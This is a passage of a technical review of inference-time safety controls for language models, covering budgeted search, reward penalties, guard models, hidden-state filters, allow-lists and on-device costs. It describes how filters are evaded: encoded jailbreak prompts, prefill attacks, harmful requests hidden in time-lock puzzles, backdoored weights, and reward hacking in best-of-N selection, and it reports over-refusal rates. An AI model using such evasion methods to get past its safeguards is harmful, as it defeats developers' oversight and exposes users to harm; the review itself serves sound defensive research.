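These methods need a rule for how much harm is too much. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) sets a fixed harm budget for the whole answer. Its algorithm, InferenceGuard, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score the harm in each new piece of text. It looks for the most helpful answer whose total harm score stays within the budget.

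The algorithm treats writing as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each decision adds a token. Ji and colleagues add one more number to the state, the remaining budget z, which starts at the full budget and changes after each cost c according to

new z = (z − c)/γ

The discount factor γ makes later costs count slightly less. Ji and colleagues train with γ = 0.999, so the effect is small. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the rule is simple subtraction. With a budget of 10 and costs of 3, 4 and 5, it gives:

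| Piece of text | Safety cost | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 |
| First | 3 | 7 |
| Second | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | −2 |

None of these pieces would exceed the budget alone, but their harm scores add up to 12, so the search rejects the continuation. It can still keep the first two pieces and look for a third with a harm score below 3.

The algorithm enforces the limit by changing the score it minimises. While z is above zero, the score is the helpfulness reward with its sign reversed. Once z falls to zero or below, the score becomes infinite. The software uses a large finite penalty instead, which in principle works just as well if it exceeds the highest possible value of the reversed reward, because any answer within the budget then scores lower than any answer over it.

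Carrying the budget forward in this way helps only if the algorithm can compare alternatives. Ji and colleagues added the budget to two methods that pick one token at a time and found that this was ineffective. The budget doesn't affect which token the method picks until the budget runs out, and by then the method cannot recover.

Tan, Dong and colleagues also add up risk over the whole answer in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, but they were responding to a different problem: defences against jailbreaks often reject harmless content.

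### The critic and the search

The remaining budget records only the harm so far. To estimate what comes next, Ji and colleagues trained a critic, a neural network that takes the base model's hidden states and z as input. It predicts whether any budget will remain at the end of the answer and what the final task cost will be. For training data, they generated five answers to each of 37,400 prompts and scored them with the reward and cost models. Because the two predictions are separate, a developer can change the size of the penalty without retraining the critic.

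The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth the size of the models it guides, but it would be a considerable addition to a model small enough for a phone.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) provides independent evidence that hidden states contain this kind of warning. It describes a classifier that reads hidden states while the text is still safe. When the classifier's scores were higher, more of the eight continuations sampled from that point later became unsafe. The researchers also simulated removing the riskiest branches, but only on 16 starting points chosen because they led to both safe and unsafe answers. In a real search, the mix of safe and unsafe answers would often be less even.

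InferenceGuard puts these parts together as follows:

1. The runtime samples 128 continuations, each 32 tokens long, from the base model.
2. It gives the large penalty to any continuation that has spent the budget or that the critic expects to spend it. It ranks the others by expected task cost.
3. If no continuation passes, it samples once more. This time it penalises the tokens that appeared in the failed attempts, at the positions where they appeared, so that the new attempts are different.
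4. It keeps the best quarter and repeats the process until the answers are complete, then returns the best one.

If the second round also fails, the algorithm continues with what it has. Like the value filter's fallback, this can let an unsafe answer through.

### The "almost surely safe" theorem

Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the budgeted problem is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. The theorem assumes an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget and a policy that achieves the lowest possible expected cost, which must be finite.

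The proof is by contradiction. If the policy had any chance of producing an answer over the budget, that chance multiplied by an infinite penalty would make its expected cost infinite. Its expected cost is finite, so the chance must be zero.

Ji and colleagues devote most of their work to showing that such a policy exists and that a critic working from hidden states can represent it. They assume that task costs are bounded and never negative, and that costs and transitions satisfy continuity conditions. The hidden states must also contain enough information to determine the costs and the next state. The expected cost is finite only if the prompt has an answer within the budget. This condition is usually easy to meet because the policy may choose any token and so can refuse, as long as the cost model gives refusals a low cost.

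### The measured safety rates

The experiments tested Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3 on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. An answer counted as safe if its total harm score was no more than 10. Methods labeled "budget" in the table use the same penalty as InferenceGuard for exceeding the harm budget.

| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward |
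|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200 with budget | 60.07% | 7.51 | 97.76% | 9.01 |
| Beam search with budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 97.36% | 10.31 |
| ARGS, using the cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

On Alpaca, the critic adds only about three percentage points. Even without it, InferenceGuard leads budgeted beam search by 29 points, and most of that lead seems to come from trying again with different tokens after a failure. That makes sense for a model that often repeats the same harmful answer. Best-of-N reached only 65.74% with 500 samples, so for many prompts Alpaca probably almost never produced an answer within the budget.

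Even with an algorithm backed by an "almost surely safe" theorem, about 9% of Alpaca's answers went over the budget. One reason is that the theorem describes the best policy over every possible sequence of tokens, while the software searches a limited number of samples from the base model, and those samples may not include a refusal. The search was easier with Beaver, which already stayed within the budget on about three-quarters of the prompts.

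The critic also makes mistakes. It learned from a finite set of answers, and a continuation passes even if its predicted chance of staying within the budget is only just over 50%.

The 100% result for Beaver has a different weakness. As in the value-filter experiments, the same model labelled the training data and judged the final answers, and here it also guided the search, so the test cannot reveal that model's mistakes. The measure can also be misleading because an answer can score as safe mainly by being useless. ARGS scored 98.4% on Beaver with a reward near zero, and one of its printed answers begins "There unfortunately currently there there are isn, yet widely available strategies".

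Another difficulty is that harmless text can add to the budget. The argument for the budget relies on costs never falling below zero, but many of the average costs in the results are negative. For example, if a reassuring introduction has a cost of −6, the budget rises from 10 to 16. Harmful text costing 14 then leaves 2, so the answer passes. The value filter had a similar problem with the petrol-bomb answer that started with a warning.

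*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) leaves jailbreaks to future work, including whether its guarantees would still hold against them.

### How more search can find worse answers

A larger search gives an imperfect safety model more chances to make a mistake. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a method that draws N answers, removes those a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. The safety model may fail to reject a harmful answer, and the reward model may then give that answer the highest reward, perhaps because it does exactly what the user asked.

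For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers are unsafe, and a filter catches 95% of them while accepting every safe answer. The filter is right 99% of the time, and a randomly chosen accepted answer is unsafe about 1.2% of the time. But if the reward model always scores unsafe answers above safe ones, the user receives an unsafe answer whenever the filter misses at least one among the N samples. The chance of this is 9.6% with 10 samples, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

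This is the worst case, and a reward model that scored safe answers higher would have the opposite effect. *Safety Hacking* concludes that a filter's average accuracy cannot by itself predict safety as N grows, because the result depends on how the two models' errors coincide. Less aggressive selection reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it.

InferenceGuard has the same weakness because it ranks answers by reward after the cost model has approved them. In the experiments that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reviews, combining several reward models reduced this kind of exploitation but did not end it. The paper also notes that organisations typically train only one reward model per domain because training them is expensive.

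### Setting a price on harm

Instead of a hard limit on each answer, a developer can put a price on harm and let the search weigh it against helpfulness. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, score each answer as

r − λc

where r is its reward, c is its safety cost and λ is the price of one unit of cost. People usually choose λ by hand. Chittepu and colleagues calculate the price at which the average cost meets a chosen limit, τ.

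They start from the policy that maximises average reward, minus a charge β for drifting from the base model, while keeping average cost at or below τ. For any fixed λ, the best policy multiplies the base probability of each complete answer by exp((r − λc)/β). This is the reweighting rule from Controlled Decoding, applied to whole answers. What remains is to find λ by minimising a function g(λ), whose slope is

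g′(λ) = τ − average cost under the reweighted policy

The function's second derivative is the average variance of the harm score divided by β, which cannot be negative. The function is therefore convex, and the average harm score never rises as λ increases. A computer can find λ by binary search, raising it when the average harm score is above τ and lowering it when the score is below τ.

To estimate the averages, Chittepu and colleagues generated 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of these data, which took about two minutes, and as a precaution used a harm penalty near the top of the resulting range. With best-of-20, the penalty was about 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.0 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Both models are small enough that they could realistically run on a home computer.

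In the results for Llama, the drawbacks grow as the harm limit gets stricter. A lower harm score means less harm, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

| Limit on average cost | Price of harm, λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

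The penalty weight on harm rises tenfold between the last two feasible limits, but the harm score falls only slightly. No penalty weight can meet a limit of −5, because the method can only select from answers the model produces.

The method's guarantee covers only the average harm score. If 99 answers score −5 and one very harmful answer scores 50, the average is −4.45, which still meets a limit of −4. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the average can miss rare, severe failures. A lower average can also come with more answers over the budget. In the InferenceGuard experiments, with 500 samples from Alpaca, a fixed penalty weight of 5 gave an average score of −1.27 and kept 52% of answers within the budget. The hard budget gave a higher average, 0.42, but kept 66% within it. A fixed penalty keeps rewarding lower scores even after an answer is within the budget, which a hard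 budget does not do.

Even the guarantee on the average is less exact than Chittepu and colleagues suggest. They treat best-of-N as a direct application of the theory, but it picks the highest-scoring sample instead of drawing from the reweighted distribution. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) says the two are equivalent only asymptotically. The approximation worked well in practice, and the average harm score stayed below every feasible limit. For methods that pick one token at a time, Chittepu and colleagues say the calculated penalty on harm is a heuristic.

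It is less clear that the method made answers safer. On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-20 with the calculated harm penalty had the best trade-off among the inference-time methods, as scored by the Beaver project's reward and cost models. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better still. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, harmlessness barely changed whether the penalty was zero, the calculated value or higher.

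Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini's ratings conflate harmlessness with helpfulness, since the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. This is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did improve steadily as the penalty on harm increased in Controlled Decoding. A simpler possibility is that best-of-20 mostly selected answers that score well on one family of cost models. Human ratings would help settle the question.

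### Spending more computation against jailbreaks

*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested search against a jailbreak that supplies the opening of a harmful answer, the same kind of attack that defeated SafeDecoding. The base model was Llama 3 8B, and a small guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored safety.

In the experiments, more elaborate searches did worse than best-of-N for the same amount of computation. At about 90 trillion operations per prompt, the attack succeeded roughly 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against a form of tree search. Best-of-N calls the guard model once per answer, while the others call it repeatedly as the text grows. Increasing the number of branches in beam search from two to four cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 56%, but raised computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations.

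Saffron-1 reduces this computation with a safety model that reads the text so far and scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token in a single call. An ordinary safety model scores one candidate continuation per call, so checking 50 possible next tokens takes 50 calls. A model like Saffron-1's could also let the value filter check every token at once.

Qiu and colleagues built the scorer by fine-tuning Llama Guard on 4 million scored tokens. At each point in the training text, they trained it only on the token that came next, because scoring every alternative would take too much compute. Tokens that never appear in the training text therefore get arbitrary scores, and Saffron-1 bans them. These include many non-English tokens, so the ban could make the model much less useful in languages other than English.

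With computation matched to best-of-32, the attack succeeded at these rates on two sets of harmful prompts:

| Method | Harmful HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Saffron-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Saffron-1 needed roughly 60 trillion operations to bring the attack's success rate down to about 40%, compared with 190 trillion for the best alternative. On HEx-PHI, widening the search from 16 beams to 32 cut the success rate from 49.7% to 38.2%, but doubling it again to 64 only cut it to 33.6%. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which combines beam search with mixing in a safety-tuned model, also found diminishing returns. A single beam gave about 80% of the safety gain at twice the usual running time, while getting the rest took three beams, a judge model and about five times the usual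 running time.

These results are more relevant to misuse than InferenceGuard's, because the prompts came with an actual attack. But the models wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, so the tests could not show whether harm returned after that point. Qiu and colleagues also checked answer quality only by looking at examples, all of them responses to harmful requests.

The Saffron-1 paper also says that its approach "applies only to closed-source LLMs". Users of a downloaded model could turn off the search, which would also give them faster answers. A developer offering Saffron-1 to willing users would still need a separate scorer for each family of models that splits text into tokens differently.

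## Check text with a separate filter, or allow only fixed forms of output

Unlike Saffron-1's scorer, a guard model reads ordinary text, so one guard can check the output of many models. Developers can apply a filter at three points. A prompt filter checks the request before the model starts writing, so a refusal takes almost no compute, but the filter has to predict harm from the request alone. An output filter checks the finished answer, usually together with the prompt, so it has more information, but the user has to wait for the whole answer. A streaming filter checks the answer while the model is writing and can stop it partway through. Some streaming filters read the text, while others read the model's hidden states.

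Researchers usually describe a filter's accuracy by its recall, the share of harmful texts it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. If 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and a filter flags 120 prompts, including 90 of the harmful ones, its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. The other 30 flagged prompts are among the 900 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 3.3%.

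### Guard models small enough to run locally

Many guard models are language models that a developer has retrained to classify text instead of answering prompts. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, reports that Meta made Llama Guard 3 from Llama 3.1 8B and that WildGuard's developers started from Mistral 7B. WildGuard checks whether the prompt has harmful intent, whether the response has harmful content, and whether the response is a refusal. Google's ShieldGemma has a version with 2 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has one with 8 billion. All of these could run on a good home computer, though the guard would have to share memory with the model it protects.

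*GLiGuard* (2026) describes an alternative that is 23 to 90 times smaller than the guards in the paper's comparison. In a single pass over the whole text, it classifies the prompt and the response as safe or unsafe, assigns any of 14 categories of harm and detects 11 jailbreak strategies. On prompts, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within 1.7 points of the best. If independent tests confirm these results, a guard could fit even on a phone.

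Good scores on standard test sets don't show how well a guard will withstand deliberate attacks. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two older guards. Prompts that passed went to one of three models (3, 7 and 24 billion parameters) that other developers had altered to answer harmful requests. The same guard then checked the answers.

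| | Llama Guard 2 8B | ShieldGemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts that passed | 34% | 79% |
| Answers to those prompts that passed | 59–67% | 83–90% |
| Passed both checks | 20–23% | 66–71% |

The last row is the product of the first two. It probably overstates how much harm got through, because the experiment counted every answer that passed, including any harmless ones. The second check was also more difficult than usual, since it covered only the answers to prompts that the same guard had already let through. When Ball and colleagues disguised the prompts by encoding them, the share that passed Llama Guard rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding.

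### TrajGuard and other filters that read hidden states

A jailbreak prompt can look innocent, but a harmful answer has to contain the harmful material. Similarly, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajGuard* that a model's hidden states at the end of a jailbreak prompt often resembled those for harmless requests. As the model wrote its answer, they moved towards those for openly harmful requests.

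TrajGuard uses this movement to decide when to examine an answer more closely:

1. Before release, the developer runs 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the model and records its hidden states in eight layers. For each layer, the software calculates the centre and spread of the two groups.
2. For each new token, it calculates r = d(harmless) − d(harmful), where each d is the distance from the current hidden state to the centre of that group, adjusted for the group's spread. A positive r means that the state is closer to the harmful group.
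3. It averages r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. It blends the result into a running score.
4. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the software pauses the answer. A language model then reads the prompt and the partial answer and judges whether they are safe. In the main tests, the protected model judged itself.
5. If the verdict is "unsafe", the answer ends there. If it is "safe", the software resets the score and the model carries on.

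Liu and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and 12 kinds of jailbreak. They compared it with two prompt filters, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard 8B. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Protected model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard 8B | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
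| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Liu and colleagues summarise these results as a 95% defence rate, which is 100% minus the average attack success rate. The models with no defence score about 35% by the same measure. TrajGuard stopped roughly 87% to 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is a better guide and the closest the results come to a recall figure. The paper doesn't report precision.

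The comparison with the guards is also a little unfair. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard can both check answers, but here they received only prompts, while TrajGuard had the answers as well. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which adding an output check to a prompt filter caught many more attacks. Even without the answers, Qwen3Guard did slightly better than TrajGuard on Mistral 7B.

TrajGuard's advantage on false positives is clearer, although the advertised rate of "below 1.5%" is misleading because it is the increase over the unprotected model's rate. On XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are safe, Vicuna 7B wrongly refused 37.0% with no defence. TrajGuard raised this by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 12.4 for Qwen3Guard. On 200 ordinary instructions, TrajGuard caused no false refusals.

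Most of this precision comes from the judge. When Liu and colleagues removed it and used only the hidden-state score, false positives rose by 18.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the full system in the same test. When they instead removed the score and called the judge every 40 tokens, false positives again rose by 1.0 point, but the average delay per answer increased from 190 to 750 milliseconds. The score therefore seems useful mainly for deciding when to call the judge. The test didn't measure attack success, so it can't show whether the score also catches attacks that regular calls to the judge would miss.

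TrajGuard typically intervened after 18 to 33 tokens, and after about 86 for the kind of attack it took longest to catch. A user could already have read that much of the answer, unless the software delayed displaying it.

Detecting harm also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, trained a classifier on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. It reached 88% precision and 97% recall on data not used in training. When the classifier flags an answer, their software, SafeNudge, inserts a hidden instruction to make the answer safe, and the model continues writing. In a test that forced the model to start by agreeing to a harmful request, the share of unsafe answers fell from 55% to 25%. The reduction is much smaller than 97% recall might suggest, probably in part because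 the model still has to follow the hidden instruction.

On an "uncensored" copy of the same model, altered to refuse less, unsafe answers fell only from 83% to 72%. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, since anyone can make or download such a copy. TrajGuard may have a similar weakness when the protected model acts as its own judge. A separate guard model would avoid this, and in the TrajGuard experiments a specially trained Qwen3Guard also did better against the two hardest kinds of attack.

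### Gradient-Controlled Decoding

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) is mainly a prompt filter, despite its name. It uses the protected model's own weights to classify the request, without training a guard model. It pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates a gradient, which describes how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error in predicting that reply. It then does the same with "Sorry".

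The method first computes reference gradients from ten safe and ten unsafe example prompts. It then finds the parts of the model where the gradients for unsafe prompts are similar to one another but different from those for safe prompts. In those parts, it compares the gradients for a new prompt with the unsafe references. If both the "Sure" and the "Sorry" gradients are similar enough, it flags the prompt and starts the answer with a phrase such as "Sorry, I can't". Chiniya and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of "first-token safety". The guarantee covers only the opening words of answers to flagged prompts, and the model still writes the rest.

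They tested the method on XSTest and on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot:

| Protected model | XSTest: precision | XSTest: recall | XSTest: harmless flagged | ToxicChat: precision | ToxicChat: recall | ToxicChat: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81% | 85% | 15.6% | 65% | 77% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% | 94% | 9.6% | 77% | 69% | 11.6% |
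| Qwen3 4B | 88% | 89% | 10.0% | 70% | 78% | 19.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 91% | 6.0% | 81% | 85% | 11.6% |

The "harmless flagged" columns are recalculated from the precision and recall. The paper reports lower false positive rates because it divides the false alarms by all prompts, including the harmful ones. For example, Llama 2 7B wrongly flagged 15 of 250 harmless XSTest prompts, or 6.0%, but the paper reports 3.3%, which is 15 out of all 450 prompts. The ToxicChat results are consistent with a sample of 500 prompts, 182 of them harmful.

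By this measure, the filter would block nearly a quarter of harmless ToxicChat prompts on Qwen3 1.7B, the model in the table most likely to run on a phone. On Llama 2 7B, the harmless questions it blocked included "How do I whittle a knife?"

Chiniya and colleagues also claim that their method produces 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, an earlier method that uses only the "Sure" gradient. This is true on XSTest, but recall there also fell from 95% to 91%. On ToxicChat, false positives rose from 1.55% of prompts to 2.54%. The method had 100% precision on a third test set, AdvBench, but AdvBench contains no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would also have 100% precision.

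Even the XSTest and ToxicChat results may be too favourable. The paper describes choosing the thresholds from the 20 example prompts in one place, but from results on XSTest and ToxicChat in another. Tuning a filter on its own test set makes it look better than it would in use. SafeDecoding did far worse in the same comparison, though, and refused about two-thirds of the harmless ToxicChat prompts.

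### What the impossibility theorem proves

All of these filters miss some attacks, and better training may never fix this completely. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models will respond to harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter can't access the model's weights when it checks a prompt.

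The proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. The standard version, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder on division by n after each squaring. Here n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Someone who knows p and q can skip almost all of the squaring by first reducing the exponent 2^t to its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

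For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 77. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The shortcut is to divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculate 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find them from n. Extra processors don't speed up the repeated squaring, because each step needs the result of the one before. The theorem assumes that no shortcut exists for people who don't know the primes, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

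The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. A language model normally writes text by using random numbers to choose each token. To disguise the puzzle and the encrypted request as an ordinary prompt, the attacker has a model write a prompt using them in place of the random numbers. Both look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the result reads like any other prompt. The receiving model recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A fast filter runs out of time before it can solve the puzzle.

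An ordinary model would not do any of this. The proof starts with any model M and constructs a modified version, M′, that looks for hidden puzzles and otherwise behaves almost exactly like M. Ball and colleagues also proved versions of the theorem for stronger filters and for filters that read the output:

| What the filter checks | Filters that fail | Assumption | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
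| Prompt | Those much faster than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | Solves puzzles that any user can create |
| Prompt | All efficient filters | One-way functions exist | Shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompt | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists | Publishes a key that any attacker can use |
| Prompt and output | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | Hides harm that takes a very long computation to reveal |

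"Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on such functions. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, but only for certain kinds of edits.

The result for output filters applies to an unusual kind of harm. In the proof, an answer counts as harmful because of something hidden in it that neither the model nor the filter can uncover in the time available. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. The theorem doesn't cover a phishing email, which has to be readable to work, although a filter may still fail to tell one from an honest message.

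### Guards that are smaller than their models

The first theorem applies only when the filter takes far less time than the model. If the model takes time t to produce each token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a million steps per token, the theorem would cover filters that took far fewer than a thousand steps. An 8-billion-parameter guard does roughly 30% as much work per token as a 27-billion-parameter model, so the theorem does not formally apply to that pair. Nor does it apply to a 3-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter guard, since the guard does more work per token than the model.

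Ball and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. They note that Llama Guard 4 has around 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest hosted models. But the theorem doesn't show that a guard of equal size would work, or that every smaller one must fail. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) are more careful in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT. They explain that the theorem does not prove that an arbitrary deployed model is vulnerable, because M′ is a specially built wrapper around M. They also note that it doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, though attackers might fool that filter in other ways.

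Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". This is reasonable if it means that an outside filter cannot guarantee safety for every possible model. The theorem proves that undetectable prompts exist for some models, but it does not show how often real attackers will find one for an ordinary model. Filters can still be useful. In the TrajGuard experiments, Qwen3Guard stopped nearly nine in ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

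Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ is contrived, but warn against dismissing it for that reason. They point to a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The risk matters most to a company that puts its own filter around weights from an untrusted source, because those weights could contain a hidden trigger. A malicious user running the model at home doesn't need this trick, because removing the filter is easier.

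A model may be able to interpret text that its small guard cannot. In the TrajGuard experiments, attacks written in code succeeded 16% to 41% of the time with or without Llama Guard 3. TrajGuard cut their average success rate from 29% to 14%, probably because it reads the model's hidden states, which reflect the meaning once the model has decoded it. TrajGuard also falls outside the theorem, which covers only filters without access to the model's internals. Every developer has that access with an open-weight model, but it doesn't guarantee that a filter will work.

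### Allowing only fixed forms of output

An allow-list doesn't have to recognise harm, as a filter does, because it permits only the outputs a developer has specified. The developer can write the list as a grammar, which is a set of rules for building permitted strings, or as a schema, which names the fields in a record and the values each can take.

The runtime enforces these rules as the model writes. At each step, it computes which tokens could still lead to a permitted string, and the sampler bans the rest.

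Consider a model that turns spoken requests into commands for a house, using this schema:

| Field | Permitted values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Command | One of ten, such as "lights_on" or "heat_off" | 10 |
| Room | One of six names | 6 |
| Date | Any date in 2027 | 365 |

A valid output is {"command": "heat_on", "room": "study", "date": "2027-01-15"}. With 10 commands, 6 rooms and 365 dates, there are 10 × 6 × 365 = 21,900 possible outputs, few enough for the developer to check every one by computer. If a user asks for a phishing email, the model may give 99% of the probability to a token that would begin one, but the sampler removes that token. A jailbreak fails for the same reason. The model still has to output a command, so one of the ten should mean "do nothing".

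A user could in principle get the model to use commands as a code for letters, but with 21,900 possible answers, each answer can encode only about three letters. A greater danger is that a permitted command might itself cause harm. If the list includes "unlock_door", the grammar allows that command whether or not the person asking lives there.

Adding one free-text field removes most of the protection. Suppose the developer adds a note of up to 200 characters. Even with only lower-case letters and spaces, there are about 10²⁸⁶ possible notes of that length, and 200 characters is enough for a fake bank alert. A user who wants a longer text can ask for the next 200 characters. The developer would then need a filter for the note, with all the weaknesses described above. A safer design would offer a list of set phrases, or have the software copy the user's own words into the field so that the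 model never writes them.

A general assistant can't work this way, because its users want prose and code on subjects nobody listed in advance. A grammar that allowed ordinary English would allow scripts for scam calls as well as sales calls, and one that allowed any valid program would allow malware. Allow-lists suit narrower jobs, such as controlling appliances or sorting messages into folders. They also need a device that prevents the user from changing the software.

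## Measure what the control costs on a phone or laptop

An allow-list usually adds little work, because it only rules out tokens. The other controls need extra models, samples or passes through the model, on a machine that may barely be able to run the model alone. Speeds measured on a data-centre chip are a poor guide to this added work, so a developer has to measure it on the kind of device people will use.

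### A measurement procedure

The developer runs the same prompts on the target device with and without the control. The weights, quantisation, runtime, sampler settings and random seed (the number that determines the sampler's random draws) stay the same, so any difference between the runs should come from the control.

| Measure | What to record in each run |
|---|---|
| Memory | Peak use by all the software involved, with a long conversation loaded |
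| Time to first token | Delay between sending the prompt and seeing the first word |
| Tokens per second | Speed of the visible answer after that |
| Battery use | Energy per answer, minus what the idle device would have used |
| Helpfulness | Ratings of answers to harmless prompts, by judges who don't know which run they came from |
| False interventions | Safe answers from the run without the control that the control changes or blocks |

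*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of language models on a flagship phone, treats memory, heat, battery capacity and speed as interacting limits. Phones slow down when they get hot, so each run should last long enough for the phone to warm up. The study also describes external power monitors for battery use, which measure electricity directly at the source.

The baseline for helpfulness should be the uncontrolled model running on the same device. In *Are We There Yet?* (2025), a study of language model applications on mobile devices, Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gave unfinished answers or copied the input when they ran on the phone. A developer who compared a controlled model on a phone with an uncontrolled one on a server might mistake these failures for effects of the control.

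The measured rate of false refusals also depends on how a developer counts them. When Wang and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on Llama 2 7B, a language model used as a judge classified 28.4% of the answers to harmless questions as refusals, while a search for typical refusal phrases flagged 65.6%. An answer can begin with an apology and still help, so the developer should read a sample of the flagged answers.

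### Memory

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A 4-billion-parameter model at four bits therefore needs about 2 GB. Adding a 1-billion-parameter guard model, also at four bits, takes another 0.5 GB, which increases the total by a quarter.

Other controls vary widely in size. Einbinder and colleagues trained a network of about 34 million parameters (67 MB at 16 bits) to estimate values. InferenceGuard runs a critic, a reward model and a cost model during the search. Ji and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, as many as the models it helped to guide.

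Memory use can be far higher than the size of the weights. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes guards for agents that operate a phone's apps, and tests them on an Android device with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip. A 2-billion-parameter guard at four bits should need about 1 GB for its weights, but the process used 3.67 GiB at its peak. Another guard, with 1.6 billion parameters, used only 1.10 GiB. These guards also read screenshots, which takes extra memory, but the difference between them is too large to estimate memory use from parameter counts alone.

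Many phones don't have enough memory for a second model. On a Google Pixel with 8 GB of memory, *Are We There Yet?* found that the operating system took 35% to 40% and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 57%. That leaves between 0.2 and 0.6 GB for everything else. A 0.5 GB guard model might fit, but only if it needed almost no working memory and the user closed every other app.

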